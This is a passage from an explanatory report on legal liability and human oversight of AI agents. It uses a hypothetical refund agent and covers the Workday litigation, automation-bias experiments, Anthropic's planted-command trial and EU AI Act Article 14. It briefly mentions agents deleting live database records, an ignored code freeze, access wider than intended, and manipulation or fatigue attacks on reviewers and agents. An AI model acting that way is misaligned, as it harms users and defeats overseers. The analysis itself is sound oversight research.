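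Enforcement of Colorado's law may be delayed because the AI company xAI is challenging it in federal court. Colorado adopted its detailed rules in November 2026. Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026) explains that xAI has 28 days from that adoption to ask the court to block the law, and that the state's attorney general cannot enforce it until 14 days after the court rules on that request. Because this restriction applies to the attorney general, it may not affect people who bring their own claims under older anti-discrimination laws.

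Retail refunds are not on Colorado's list, but the law would apply to the retailer if it used a similar agent to choose which job applicants to interview.

### Workday's job applicants

A federal case in California raises the question of who made a decision when one company's software screens applicants for another. Derek Mobley says that employers using software from Workday, which sells tools for managing staff, rejected him for more than 100 jobs, sometimes within hours. He sued Workday, which had not itself considered him for a job, alleging discrimination based on race, age and disability.

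American anti-discrimination laws define "employer" to include an employer's agents. In 2024 Judge Rita Lin allowed *Mobley v. Workday* to continue on the theory that Workday could be an agent of its customers. JD Supra's *OFCCP Week In Review* (2024) quotes her reasoning that employers "cannot escape liability for discrimination by delegating their traditional functions". Epstein Becker Green's *California District Court Rules That Software Vendor Is Subject to Title VII* reports that she found Mobley's allegation sufficient at that stage. He alleged that customers had delegated the rejection of applicants to Workday's tools.

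In this theory, the agent is the company Workday. The court did not treat the software as an agent, so nobody has to decide whether an algorithm can act on an employer's behalf. The theory gives rejected applicants another company to sue without excusing the employers. It also gives vendors a reason to deny that their products decide anything. In ITPro's *‘The claims in the suit are false’*, a Workday spokesperson said that the company's tools "don't make hiring decisions" and that customers keep full control of hiring.

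In June 2026 Lin refused most of Workday's latest request to dismiss parts of the case. Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire* stresses that this was not a final ruling on whether anyone had suffered discrimination. More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. On 10 November Workday asked Lin to break up that group and reject wider group claims, which could cover millions of applicants. Infobae's *Demandan a Workday por presunta discriminación de su software de IA* (2026) reports Workday's argument that each customer sets up and uses the software differently, and that the applicants have not proved that its tools evaluated most of the applications. Lin plans to hold a hearing on the wider claims in March 2027.

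The dispute over whether applicants can sue as a group may matter as much as the theory of agency, because few rejected applicants could afford to investigate a screening tool alone. Boursorama's *Workday affirme que des millions de candidats à un emploi ne peuvent* reports that, according to experts, there have been few lawsuits about such tools partly because many applicants do not know that employers use them.

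### Whether a human reviewer should reduce liability

Workday's defence relies on people at other companies having made the final decision. A human decision-maker can reduce a company's share of the loss in this way when the person works for someone else or, like McGee when he drove the Tesla, for nobody. But if a retailer's own reviewer carelessly approves an agent's wrong refusal of a refund, the retailer is liable for the reviewer's mistake as well as the agent's. Having reviewers could help the retailer only as evidence that it took reasonable care.

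Baker Botts advises companies to keep evidence such as records of testing and of human oversight in high-stakes decisions. There is a good argument for giving companies credit for this evidence, because negligence law requires people to take sensible precautions, and a company that gets no credit for paying reviewers has less reason to keep them.

But if any reviewer counts, a company will hire the cheapest one. The retailer could assign all 480 daily requests to one person, who would have a minute for each in an eight-hour day. Its records would show that a person had approved every refund. Htin warns that the person in such a role becomes a "liability sponge", much like Elish's moral crumple zone.

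A court could instead make the deployer pay for every wrongful harm, whether or not it used reviewers. The retailer would then employ reviewers only if they prevented enough mistakes to justify their cost, and could otherwise spend the money on something better, such as giving the agent more reliable delivery records. This works well if injured people claim their losses, but if most don't, the retailer pays for only a fraction of the harm and will employ too few reviewers.

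Htin argues for giving credit only to oversight that can work, which goes beyond the EU AI Act's duty to have people oversee high-risk systems. Under this standard, a deployer would be negligent if it put a person in the loop without designing the work around what people can do. For high-stakes decisions, this might mean having reviewers record their own opinion before seeing the system's output, showing them when the system is working outside the kind of data it learned from, and training them on its typical failures. Colorado's definition of meaningful human review is similar. The reviewer must have authority to override the decision, consider the available primary evidence and not default to the system's output. The law requires this review only when someone asks for it after an unfavourable decision, and only as far as is commercially reasonable.

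This approach gives companies the best incentive of the three, but it could reward paperwork, because a training certificate is easier to produce than proof that reviewers catch mistakes. Courts could reduce this problem by asking how many mistakes the reviewers caught. If the retailer showed that its reviewers corrected 400 of the agent's 600 wrong proposals, that would be far better evidence of care than a policy document or a list of approvals.

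### The 600 wrong refunds

Without reviewers, the agent would make 600 wrong decisions each month. Some of these would grant refunds that the retailer should have refused, and the retailer would lose its own money. Only customers who were wrongly refused a refund would have a claim.

Most refund claims need only contract law. A customer has to prove the purchase and show that the returns policy entitled them to a refund. It makes no difference whether a clerk or an AI agent refused the refund, or how careful the retailer was, so the argument that the agent acted on its own would fail even outside California.

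Negligence would matter more if the agent misled someone. Suppose it tells a customer that they have 90 days to return a coat, when the policy allows about 30, and the customer waits too long to get a refund. This is close to what happened to Moffatt. If the retailer's records showed that the agent was wrong 6% of the time, the retailer would have little chance of arguing that the mistake was unforeseeable. An executive's sincere belief in the dashboard's 98% figure would not help much, because negligence depends on what a reasonable company would have known.

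The Hand formula gives a rough test of whether removing the reviewers was itself careless. Let C be their monthly cost, as before, and h the average harm to customers from each of the 400 mistakes they prevent. (For a refund that the retailer wrongly pays, that harm is zero.) Keeping the reviewers was a reasonable precaution if

C < 400h.

The earlier calculation used w, the combined cost to the retailer and the customer. Negligence law usually covers only harm to other people, so h is smaller than w. The retailer could therefore pass this legal test and still have made a bad business decision.

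Even if keeping every reviewer was not worth the cost, the retailer could be negligent for removing them all, because a court can also consider cheaper precautions. The retailer could have kept a smaller team to check only the refusals, which would have cost less and prevented almost the same harm to customers.

The retailer might recover some of its losses from the developer. It would have a strong case if the developer had hidden a known fault, or had secretly paid people to correct the agent and then advertised the result as the agent's own. If the developer had disclosed the 94% honestly, the retailer would have little basis for a claim.

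In practice the retailer would probably pay for only some of the wrong refusals. Moffatt's case took about 15 months from the first refund application to the decision, for $812.02, and few people would spend that long pursuing a refund for a kettle. Some customers will never realise that the refusal was wrong. If customers could claim as a group, they would have one advantage over Workday's applicants, because the same retailer applied the same agent and policy to all of them. But each would still have to show that they were entitled to a refund.

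### Rules that name a manager

A company may treat small payments to customers as a cost of doing business, and the managers who chose the system may face no consequences. In the United Kingdom, the Senior Managers and Certification Regime makes senior managers at financial firms personally accountable. It began with banks in 2016 and later extended to insurers and most other financial firms. Each senior manager has a written statement of their responsibilities, and if the firm breaks a rule in one of those areas, the regulator can fine the manager by showing that they did not take reasonable steps to prevent it.

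The Prudential Regulation Authority has already used the regime to penalise a manager who relied too much on a technology supplier. In 2018 many customers of the bank TSB could not use their accounts after it moved the accounts to a new computer system. In 2023 the regulator fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for not taking reasonable steps to make sure the bank had enough assurance that its main supplier was ready to run the system.

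The UK's Senior Managers and Certification Regime has no senior role specific to AI, so responsibility falls on whoever runs the part of the business that uses it. In January 2026 a House of Commons committee asked the Financial Conduct Authority to publish guidance by the end of the year on how much assurance it expects from senior managers when their firms use AI.

A named manager could become another moral crumple zone if they had to answer for a system they could not change or switch off. The British regime reduces this risk because it applies to senior people and holds them only to what they could reasonably have done. It does not compensate customers, who still have to claim from the firm.

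Most retailers are outside the regime unless they also sell financial products. A retailer that makes someone accountable for its AI agent could still hold that person to the same standard of reasonable steps.

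## How well people supervise AI systems

If the retailer had to show that it took reasonable steps with its refund agent, it would probably point to its reviewers. Governments and companies often make the same argument, assuming that a system is safe enough to use if a person checks its work. The retailer can at least show that its reviewers catch 400 of the agent's 600 wrong proposals each month, but few organisations have such a count. When researchers plant mistakes and ask people to find them, people often miss most of them.

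### The work that automation leaves to people

Psychologists had doubts about human supervision long before AI agents existed. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes how engineers tended to see the operators of industrial plants as unreliable and automated as much of the operators' work as possible. The operators kept the tasks that engineers could not work out how to automate, and also had to watch the machinery and take over if it failed.

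Skills fade without practice, so an experienced operator who has spent years watching a machine may no longer be skilled at running it when it fails, which is when the plant is hardest to control. Bainbridge also reported a concern that the automated plants of the time relied on operators who had learned to run them by hand, and that later recruits would not have those skills.

Even a highly motivated person cannot pay close attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which little happens. One traditional remedy was to make operators keep a log, but Bainbridge observed that "people can write down numbers without noticing what they are". Operators also have no good way to tell which of a computer's decisions to reject if the company installed it because it makes better decisions than they do.

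Refund reviewers have an easier job than plant operators in some ways. A refund can wait while someone looks into it, and about one in 17 of the agent's proposals is wrong, which is often enough to keep reviewers in practice. If the agent were right 99.9% of the time, the whole desk would see only one wrong proposal every two working days, and reviewers who had only ever approved proposals might not recognise it.

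Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that Bainbridge's problem applies to AI agents, and that supervising them weakens the abilities needed to do it. An agent produces plans, tool requests and results faster than its user can read them. The user is usually also trying to do their own work, and after enough permission requests they stop paying close attention to what they approve. This is a position paper and reports no experiment of its own. Some of its evidence on fading skills comes from other uses of AI, such as writing essays, so it makes the decline plausible but doesn't show how fast it happens in people who supervise agents.

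Even alert people may show automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Linda Skitka and colleagues demonstrated it in 1999 in experiments on flying. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), people followed automated recommendations that they would not have made themselves, and cross-checked less when automation was present.

### Policies that require a reviewer

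Many governments responded to worries about algorithms by requiring a person to oversee them. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) examined 41 such policies and found two flaws. The evidence suggests that people cannot do the job the policies give them. As a result, the policies make faulty algorithms look legitimate without fixing them.

Suppose a benefits office wants to use software that flags claims as likely fraud, and critics object that it flags too many honest people. The office answers the objection by promising that an official will make every final decision, and on that basis it buys the software, which still flags the same honest people. If the official then approves a wrong accusation, they become a "moral crumple zone", a person whom both the office and the software's supplier can blame.

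A poor reviewer is better than none if the office would have used the software anyway, since even a tired official will catch some mistakes. But if the office bought the software only because having a reviewer made it seem safe, the right comparison is with how the office worked before, and the people the office serves could be worse off. Green would therefore require agencies to produce evidence that their proposed oversight works, and submit it to public review, before they adopt an algorithm.

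Green's argument that these policies give false reassurance depends on the claim that people supervise algorithms badly. If officials caught nearly all the wrong accusations, promising a human reviewer would be a good answer to the critics. Several newer experiments have tested how many errors people catch.

### Anthropic's planted commands

Anthropic based its decision to make an automated check the default in Claude Code partly on a trial with 1,053 paid testers. The testers worked on a coding task in a test environment while the agent asked their permission to run individual commands. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the one in an ordinary request, and a research company recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous could run. The testers knew someone was evaluating them but not what the evaluation measured. Anthropic also ran its automated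 check on the same commands.

| | The check blocked the command | The check allowed the command | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person rejected the command | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| The person approved the command | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers stopped 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and the check stopped 89%. The table also shows that using both would have raised the share stopped only to 89.6%, because the testers rejected just six of the 116 dangerous commands that the check allowed. Combining human review with a software check can work well if people catch what the software misses, which the testers rarely did.

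Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the check's rate stayed the same. Fatigue or habit probably explains the decline, but not most of the failures, because testers approved about five out of six dangerous commands even early in a session. They may have found the commands hard to read, or assumed that a request in a test environment was safe.

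Anthropic may be right that many users click without reading, but the 97% approval rate it cites for permission requests in everyday use is weak evidence on its own. Most of the requests are harmless, and the refund reviewers also approve nearly every proposal while catching two-thirds of the mistakes. Anthropic had to plant mistakes because careful reviewers can't be told from careless ones without knowing which cases were wrong.

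Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for a whole task, compared with 3% of single permission requests. A plan is easier to judge because it describes the work in terms the user cares about, and users see few plans. But many users may have rejected a plan because they wanted something different, so the 39% doesn't show that they would notice a dangerous step in one.

The trial has important limits:

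- The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose, which could have made them careless. Knowing that they were under evaluation could have had the opposite effect.
- Each tester met one dangerous command, in one type of work. The result may not carry over to people whose whole job is to review.
- The 89% counts only dangerous commands. A check that blocked everything would have scored 100% and been useless.
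- Anthropic tested its own product, and it benefits if customers let Claude Code work for longer without interruption.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged between May and June 2026. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting records from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions where users approved actions by hand and 2.4% of those that used the automated check. The comparison avoids the artificial setting, but an AI model graded the harm, and Claude Code users could choose between the two modes, so those who approved actions by hand may have been doing riskier work.

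Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, accepts that asking people to click "OK" every few steps won't make them safe, but points out that the check still misses 11% of dangerous commands. Anthropic itself advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems personally, which is sensible if they do so more carefully than the testers reviewed commands.

If the refund reviewers had performed like Anthropic's testers, they would have caught about 82 of the agent's 600 wrong proposals and let 518 through. The dashboard would have shown 94.8%, barely better than the agent alone. The reviewers actually do much better, perhaps because reviewing is their whole job, while Anthropic's testers were trying to finish another task.

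### Doctors who receive wrong advice

Medicine is a useful comparison because doctors have long training and a strong reason to be careful. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms for signs of cancer, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

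| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups did almost equally well when the suggestions were right, so testing them only on those cases would have hidden how differently they handled wrong suggestions. When the suggestions were wrong, the very experienced group resisted them more than twice as often as the inexperienced group, but still gave the wrong rating more than half of the time.

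The researchers invented the suggestions, so the result doesn't measure the accuracy of any real product. Nearly a third of the later suggestions were wrong, compared with the refund agent's 6%. It is hard to say which way that biases the result, because frequent mistakes could make readers more suspicious, while rare ones might be harder to spot but would do less harm overall.

Training people in AI doesn't seem to stop its errors from misleading them. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan between June and August 2025. According to NEJM Clinician, its 44 doctors had completed a 20-hour course on AI, and each diagnosed six fictitious patients. They could consult ChatGPT, and about 70% did. One group received correct suggestions, and the other received suggestions to which the researchers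 had added serious errors. The second group scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning.

*Can AI Make Physicians Better at Diagnosis?* (Qazi, 2026) reports a difference of 14 percentage points "relative to unassisted physicians". But the comparison group received error-free advice, which may have raised its scores. The trial therefore cannot show how much of the difference came from the harm of bad advice and how much from any benefit of good advice.

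A simulated study of 223 health professionals measured their accuracy both with and without AI advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that correct advice made them much more likely to decide correctly, and that wrong advice left them less accurate than they were with no advice. It also reports that people defer more to AI when its output is harder to check, and that showing them the reasons for a recommendation does not reliably help and sometimes increases their trust in a wrong one. This suggests that reviewers at the refund desk would question the agent least about matters they have no record of, such as whether a kettle arrived cracked.

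A randomised trial with real patients found less sign of automation bias. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared doctors' notes written with and without a chatbot's help. The researchers could not reliably tell the two sets apart, either overall or on any of five topics, including diagnosis and treatment. They concluded that the doctors had not simply adopted the chatbot's assessments. But the researchers did not plant errors, so the trial doesn't show how many the doctors would have caught.

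### Recruiters and lenders with a biased adviser

In the medical experiments, people trusted AI too much. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre found a different problem when it tested whether human oversight prevents discrimination. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024), ran the experiment in three steps:

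1. In Italy and Germany, 528 members of the public played the part of applicants. They added up numbers for five minutes, as a stand-in for work, and then decided how much of a loan to repay.
2. The researchers trained AI models to predict who would do well. A "fair" version ignored gender and nationality. A "generic" version used both, and strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.
3. Then 1,411 human resources and banking professionals chose between applicants in 12 pairs. Some chose alone, some saw the fair AI's grades, and others saw the generic AI's grades. The researchers told the last group that relying on the AI might lead them to discriminate.

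The professionals earned more if the applicants they chose did well, and most would have earned significantly more by always following either AI. Yet even when an AI clearly graded one applicant higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, barely more often than chance. They followed the fair AI no more than the biased one.

Professionals resisted the generic AI's advice, but its bias still affected their choices. Those who chose without AI somewhat favoured women and Germans. Those who saw the generic AI's grades discriminated against women and Italians. The fair AI removed the gender bias but not the preference for Germans. Each grade probably had only a small influence, but the generic AI's grades always favoured the same groups.

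People weakened the influence of both the generic AI and the fair AI, which Gaudeul and colleagues describe as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to follow a machine's advice, rather than automation bias. The researchers would probably have seen more discrimination if the generic AI had made the choices alone, and less preference for Germans if the fair AI had. EU Policy Lab's own account, *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it.

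A reviewer who often disagrees with an AI system is therefore not necessarily a good one. In interviews after the experiment, 13 of the professionals said they lacked feedback on how their decisions turned out and wanted clearer guidance on when to overrule the AI. They also put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. In the experiment they were choosing between strangers for a few euros, so real recruiters might behave differently. Kaya and Bogers (2026), who study hiring at the Danish job site Jobindex and the IT University of Copenhagen, note that researchers have seldom compared the fairness of decisions made by people, AI and the two together.

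### Oversight in name only

Reviewers may miss errors through inattention, but some review steps give even an attentive reviewer no real chance of catching them. Such a step is called nominal oversight. The review of the forty wrong refusals was nominal because the reviewers' summary had the wrong date.

Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, use the term "fictional human oversight" for an arrangement that appears to have human supervision but in which the reviewer lacks the practical capacity to exercise independent judgement, because they lack time, expertise, evidence, authority or incentives. A reviewer who has full power to overrule the system but only six seconds per case is in much the same position as one with plenty of time and no such power.

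*Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) focuses on how organisations talk about oversight. The term, modelled on greenwashing, means using phrases like "human in the loop" to make a system sound safe without saying what the person does or whether it helps. The paper points out that "loop" once described a circuit in which a machine sent information to a human controller and received instructions back. The phrase now covers anyone near a decision, including someone who only receives copies of it.

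Some protections in European data protection law apply only to decisions based solely on automated processing, which gives companies another reason to say that a person is involved. According to Wilson and colleagues, people affected by systems with some human involvement may lose those protections and still learn very little about what the human did.

Nominal oversight and humanwashing can occur separately. The retailer could sincerely believe that its reviewers could have caught the wrong dates, and never mention the reviewers in public. It could also have excellent reviewers and advertise that "a human checks every refund", which would be humanwashing only in the mild sense that it gave no evidence for the claim.

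Reviewers may be supervising a system effectively even if they rarely reject its output, as the refund desk shows. Kasneci and Kasneci suggest measuring how many deliberately inserted errors reviewers find, how long they spend on each case and how often they overrule the system.

### Meaningful human control and a tired reviewer

People who worried about autonomous weapons wanted a stricter standard than the presence of a human. According to *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025), the campaign group Article 36 introduced the term "meaningful human control" in a 2013 report on British weapons. People later applied the term to other kinds of AI, but it has no definition that everyone accepts.

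Santoni de Sio and Van den Hoven (2018) propose two conditions for human control in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. One, the tracking condition, requires a system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the facts that matter to those reasons. They illustrate it with software trained to tell wolves from huskies, which worked well only because most of the wolf photographs had snow in the background. It would have mistaken a husky in the snow for a wolf, so it was not tracking the difference people cared about.

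The tracing condition requires that the outcome be traceable to at least one person involved in designing or using the system. That person must understand, or be in a position to understand, what the system can do and that others may hold them responsible for its effects.

Near the end of a long shift, a refund reviewer might approve an AI agent's mistaken proposal after only a few seconds. For example, the agent might propose refusing a refund for a coat with a broken zip because it has mistaken a tailor's inspection for an alteration.

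One way to test tracking is to ask whether different facts would have led to a different result. The reviewer approved the refusal although the tailor had not altered the coat, and would also have approved it if the tailor had. The reviewer's judgement therefore had no effect on the outcome. The desk as a whole could still meet the tracking condition, because Santoni de Sio and Van den Hoven do not require a system to track the reviewer's reasons in particular. The desk could instead track the reasons of the managers who wrote the returns policy, which the agent applies correctly 94% of the time. Whether 94% is enough depends on a threshold that Santoni de Sio and Van den Hoven say may vary with the purpose.

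A reviewer's name on a refusal is not enough to trace responsibility to them if they were too tired, or had too little time, to understand the case. Some philosophers compare such situations to drunk driving. A driver who is too drunk to control the car when it crashes is still responsible because they chose to drink beforehand. Similarly, if a manager gave the reviewer more cases than anyone could read, responsibility for the refusal traces back to that manager.

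The tired reviewer contributes nothing to control, but the desk may still satisfy both conditions through other people's decisions. Meaningful human control therefore requires more than a signature, though it could in principle allow an agent to work without any reviewer. It also doesn't guarantee good results, since a retailer could have complete control over an agent that it deliberately set to refuse valid claims.

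### Time, information and a reason to disagree

Defenders of human review can reasonably say that many of these experiments tested people in conditions where anyone would do badly. The testers had to interrupt their own work to read commands, and the doctors in Pakistan were judging fictitious patients. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a study of software developers, warns that most research on supervising AI is either theoretical or based on controlled experiments with artificial checking tasks. People may supervise AI well if they have enough time, the information they need and a reason to disagree.

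Some of the evidence supports this. Experience helped the radiologists resist wrong suggestions, and Anthropic's testers did better early in a session. Claude Code's users reject plans much more often than single commands. The Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025) summarises Green's point that overseers often have many cases and a tight schedule.

But none of these conditions is enough by itself. The recruiters and lenders had a financial reason to choose well and had been warned about the generic AI's bias. They disagreed with the AI constantly but could not tell which disagreements would improve the result. More time would not have helped the reviewers who saw the wrong date. The doctors had training and could choose whether to use the AI's advice, but errors in that advice still lowered their scores.

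Better AI also makes the reviewer's job harder. Wilson and colleagues cite a survey by Vaccaro and colleagues of more than a hundred studies, which found that people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The losses were mainly in tasks that involved making decisions, and there were gains in tasks that involved creating something. Combining people and AI improved results when the people were better than the AI, but made them worse when the AI was better, as Bainbridge's point about checking a superior decision-maker would suggest.

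The reviewers at the refund desk do better than that average, removing two-thirds of the agent's mistakes. But if the developer's next version made only 100 wrong proposals a month out of 10,000, the reviewers could easily do more harm than good. If they wrongly overruled just 2% of the 9,900 correct proposals, they would add 198 mistakes, more than the agent had made.

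## Designing human oversight that works

When reviewers would do more harm than good, the retailer can stop using them or change what it asks them to do. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) offer a framework for designing such work in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, which grew out of a 2025 seminar on human oversight. They define oversight as a deliberate activity in which people monitor an AI system and step in when its risks call for it. They judge it by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, so the retailer could not meet their standard just by showing that a person had approved every refund.

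### What a reviewer needs

In this framework, people can monitor a system only if signs of trouble are available to them and they notice and correctly interpret those signs. They can intervene only if they have the authority, skill and willingness to act, and acting is practical in the time they have. Someone reviewing an agent's proposals therefore needs knowledge, information, time and the power to refuse, and must not be penalised for refusing.

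A reviewer has to know what a wrong answer looks like and what evidence would reveal one. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) studied 36 people overseeing AI agents that worked on code. They ran tests and inspected the results, but never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. They were about equally confident on every task, although they found many more defects on some than on others. A refund reviewer could make the same mistake by reading the agent's summary carefully and never opening the courier's record.

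Mitchell and colleagues recommend that reviewers regularly do the underlying task without AI so that their skills don't fade. The retailer could send each reviewer a few requests a day with no AI proposal attached, which would also let it measure how often reviewers make mistakes of their own.

The reviewer needs to see what an action will do and whether anyone can undo it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents that work on people's files. In 31 of them, the approval request told the user too little, typically because it showed a command and not its effect. For example, a request to run a short set-up script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever the script contains. Tencent's coding assistant, a case study in IMDA's framework, explains commands in plain language, for example by telling the user that a long database command will make a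 compressed copy and leave the original unchanged. This helps if the explanation is right, but a model that writes both the command and the explanation could make the same mistake in both.

Reviewers need enough time to use their other advantages. Someone with 20 seconds per case cannot open the courier's record, however much they know. Reviewers should also be able to give more than a yes or no. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners grant permissions, recommends letting users say whether they are refusing one action or ruling out a whole approach.

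Reviewers who can refuse a proposal may still have reasons to approve it. If the retailer pays a bonus for cases closed per hour, or makes reviewers justify refusals but not approvals, it encourages them to agree with the agent. Mitchell and colleagues would remove such targets and keep anyone who benefits from an approval out of oversight. IMDA suggests that for high-risk actions a reviewer might have to write a justification before either approving or rejecting, so that both take similar effort. The retailer should not reward refusals either, because reviewers would then overrule correct proposals.

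Gaube and colleagues warn that oversight without these conditions creates only an illusion of control. They turned their framework into a template and tried it on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, the template revealed that two people shared the role of overseer and that each might leave the job to the other. But the trials tested whether the template helped people think through an arrangement, not whether reviewers then caught more errors.

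The framework also covers people who never see an individual proposal. Some look at results in bulk and change the system, and others check that it complies with laws and contracts. Each of the forty wrong refusals at the refund desk looked plausible alone, but someone tracking the agent's refusals for late returns might have seen the number jump after the developer's update.

### When each design fails

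Approving every action works best when there are few actions and each one matters. Many routine requests wear out the reviewer. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats attention as a limited budget and compares a system that asks for approval five times with one that asks 300 times. The second has more formal oversight, but its reviewer is more likely to approve a malicious action among the harmless ones. This result comes from modelling, not a study of people, though it fits the decline in Anthropic's trial as sessions went on. Attackers could also exploit this fatigue. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites work at Google DeepMind that anticipates attacks designed to tire reviewers or mislead them with harmless-looking summaries.

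Approving a plan is much less work for the reviewer, but *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that someone who approves a high-level plan cannot catch low-level errors in its execution. The refund agent's plan might be to find the order, check the date and the condition of the goods, and then decide. A manager would rightly approve this plan, and the agent could follow it exactly but use the wrong date. People also trust plans and tests more than they should. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, which interviewed 17 experienced developers, found that some treated passing tests as a guarantee that an agent's code was correct.

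Fixed limits, such as a maximum refund, need no human attention once they are in place. They fail when nobody thought to forbid the harmful action, or when software cannot recognise it. A maximum refund would stop a huge payment, but it would not help a customer who is wrongly refused a refund by the agent.

Checking a sample of decisions afterwards is better for measuring errors than for preventing them. Suppose the retailer let the agent settle everything and checked 300 of the 10,000 decisions at random, spending five minutes on each. In 25 hours it would find about 18 errors, enough to estimate that the agent gets between 3% and 9% of its decisions wrong. It would correct those errors and leave about 582 others. The sample can also miss rare faults entirely, and there is about a 30% chance that it would include none of the forty wrong refusals. Checking afterwards gives no protection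 when nobody can undo the action.

A stop control works only if someone notices a problem in time. The refund agent handles about one request a minute during working hours, so a supervisor who notices a fault after an hour has about 60 decisions to trace. The retailer also needs a plan for the requests that keep arriving after the agent stops. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* classes reporting an irreversible action only after taking it as notification, not control.

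Most organisations will need several of these designs at once. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a common arrangement in which software first blocks actions on a forbidden list, then allows those on a low-risk list, and sends the rest to a person. It sorts actions by how much damage they could do and whether anyone can reverse them. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) adds that an organisation should explicitly choose a kind of oversight for each of payments, deletions and outgoing messages, though the choices can differ. The retailer might choose as follows.

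| What the agent does | Can the retailer undo it? | Oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Looks up an order | There is nothing to undo | A log of what it read |
| Pays a small refund | Yes, but recovering the money costs more than it is worth | A limit in the payment system, and samples afterwards |
| Pays a large refund | Only with difficulty | A reviewer approves it first |
| Refuses a small refund | Yes, if somebody notices | Samples afterwards, and an easy way for the customer to reach a person |
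| Refuses a large refund | Yes, if somebody notices | A reviewer approves it first |
| Changes where refunds go | Not after the money has gone | The agent has no permission to do it |

### Why limits in the connected systems hold

An agent's instructions are text, like nearly everything else its model reads, including messages from customers. The model works out its next request from all of this text. The instruction "never refund more than the limit" therefore makes a larger refund much less likely, but not impossible. A customer might write that a manager has already approved an exception, and the model might accept this. The model might also misread an amount without anyone trying to trick it.

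The payment system receives an amount and a credential showing who is asking, compares them with a stored rule, and rejects the payment if the amount is too high. It does not read the conversation, so the outcome is the same whether the request came from a trick, a misreading or a fault in the model. Replit's code freeze failed because no such rule enforced it, and Kiro's access to a live service was wider than its operators thought. IMDA advises organisations to prefer limits that follow fixed logic, and warns that safeguards written into an agent's instructions "may be bypassed or 'forgotten'".

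A limit of this kind works only if the agent cannot change it. If the agent's credential also lets it edit payment settings, it could raise its own maximum. The limit also has to cover every route to the same result. A maximum refund achieves little if the agent can issue gift cards of any value, or pay a thousand refunds just under the maximum in one afternoon. The retailer would also need a limit on the daily total.

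One of IMDA's case studies describes a strict form of oversight. Terminal 3, a data-privacy company in Hong Kong, uses an agent to run its monthly payroll. Before each run, the human resources director issues a digital authorisation listing which employee records the agent may use, which expense claims are eligible and the most it may transfer in total. The agent sees only reference codes, never salaries or bank details. Secure hardware checks each action against the authorisation, and blocks and records anything outside it, so the design doesn't rely on the agent behaving as intended. The account comes from Terminal 3 itself, which sells this technology.

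Some risks are hard to express as a rule. For example, the retailer can't use a payment limit to determine whether a kettle arrived cracked. In such cases it needs a person's judgement, or another AI model's, and has to accept that either will sometimes be wrong.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, which include many used in hiring, education and access to essential services. Refunds are not on its list, but an agent that ranked the retailer's job applicants would be. The text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page has five paragraphs:

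1. The provider, which is the Act's word for the developer, must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use.
2. Oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from misuse that the provider could reasonably foresee.
3. Oversight must be in proportion to the system's risks, its level of autonomy and its context. The provider can build measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both.
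4. The provider must supply the system in a form that enables the people overseeing it to do five things, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. The table below lists them.
5. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. The law can waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum where it would be disproportionate.

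| Paragraph 4 | What the overseer must be able to do | With the agent that ranks applicants |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for anomalies | Know that it may misjudge unusual careers, and notice if it starts rejecting everyone from one college |
| (b) | Stay aware of automation bias | Remember that a confident ranking can be wrong |
| (c) | Interpret the output correctly | Know whether a score of 80 means a strong match or only a better one than 80% of applicants |
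| (d) | Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Interview someone it ranked last |
| (e) | Intervene, or stop it so that it halts in a safe state | Pause it without automatically rejecting the applications still waiting |

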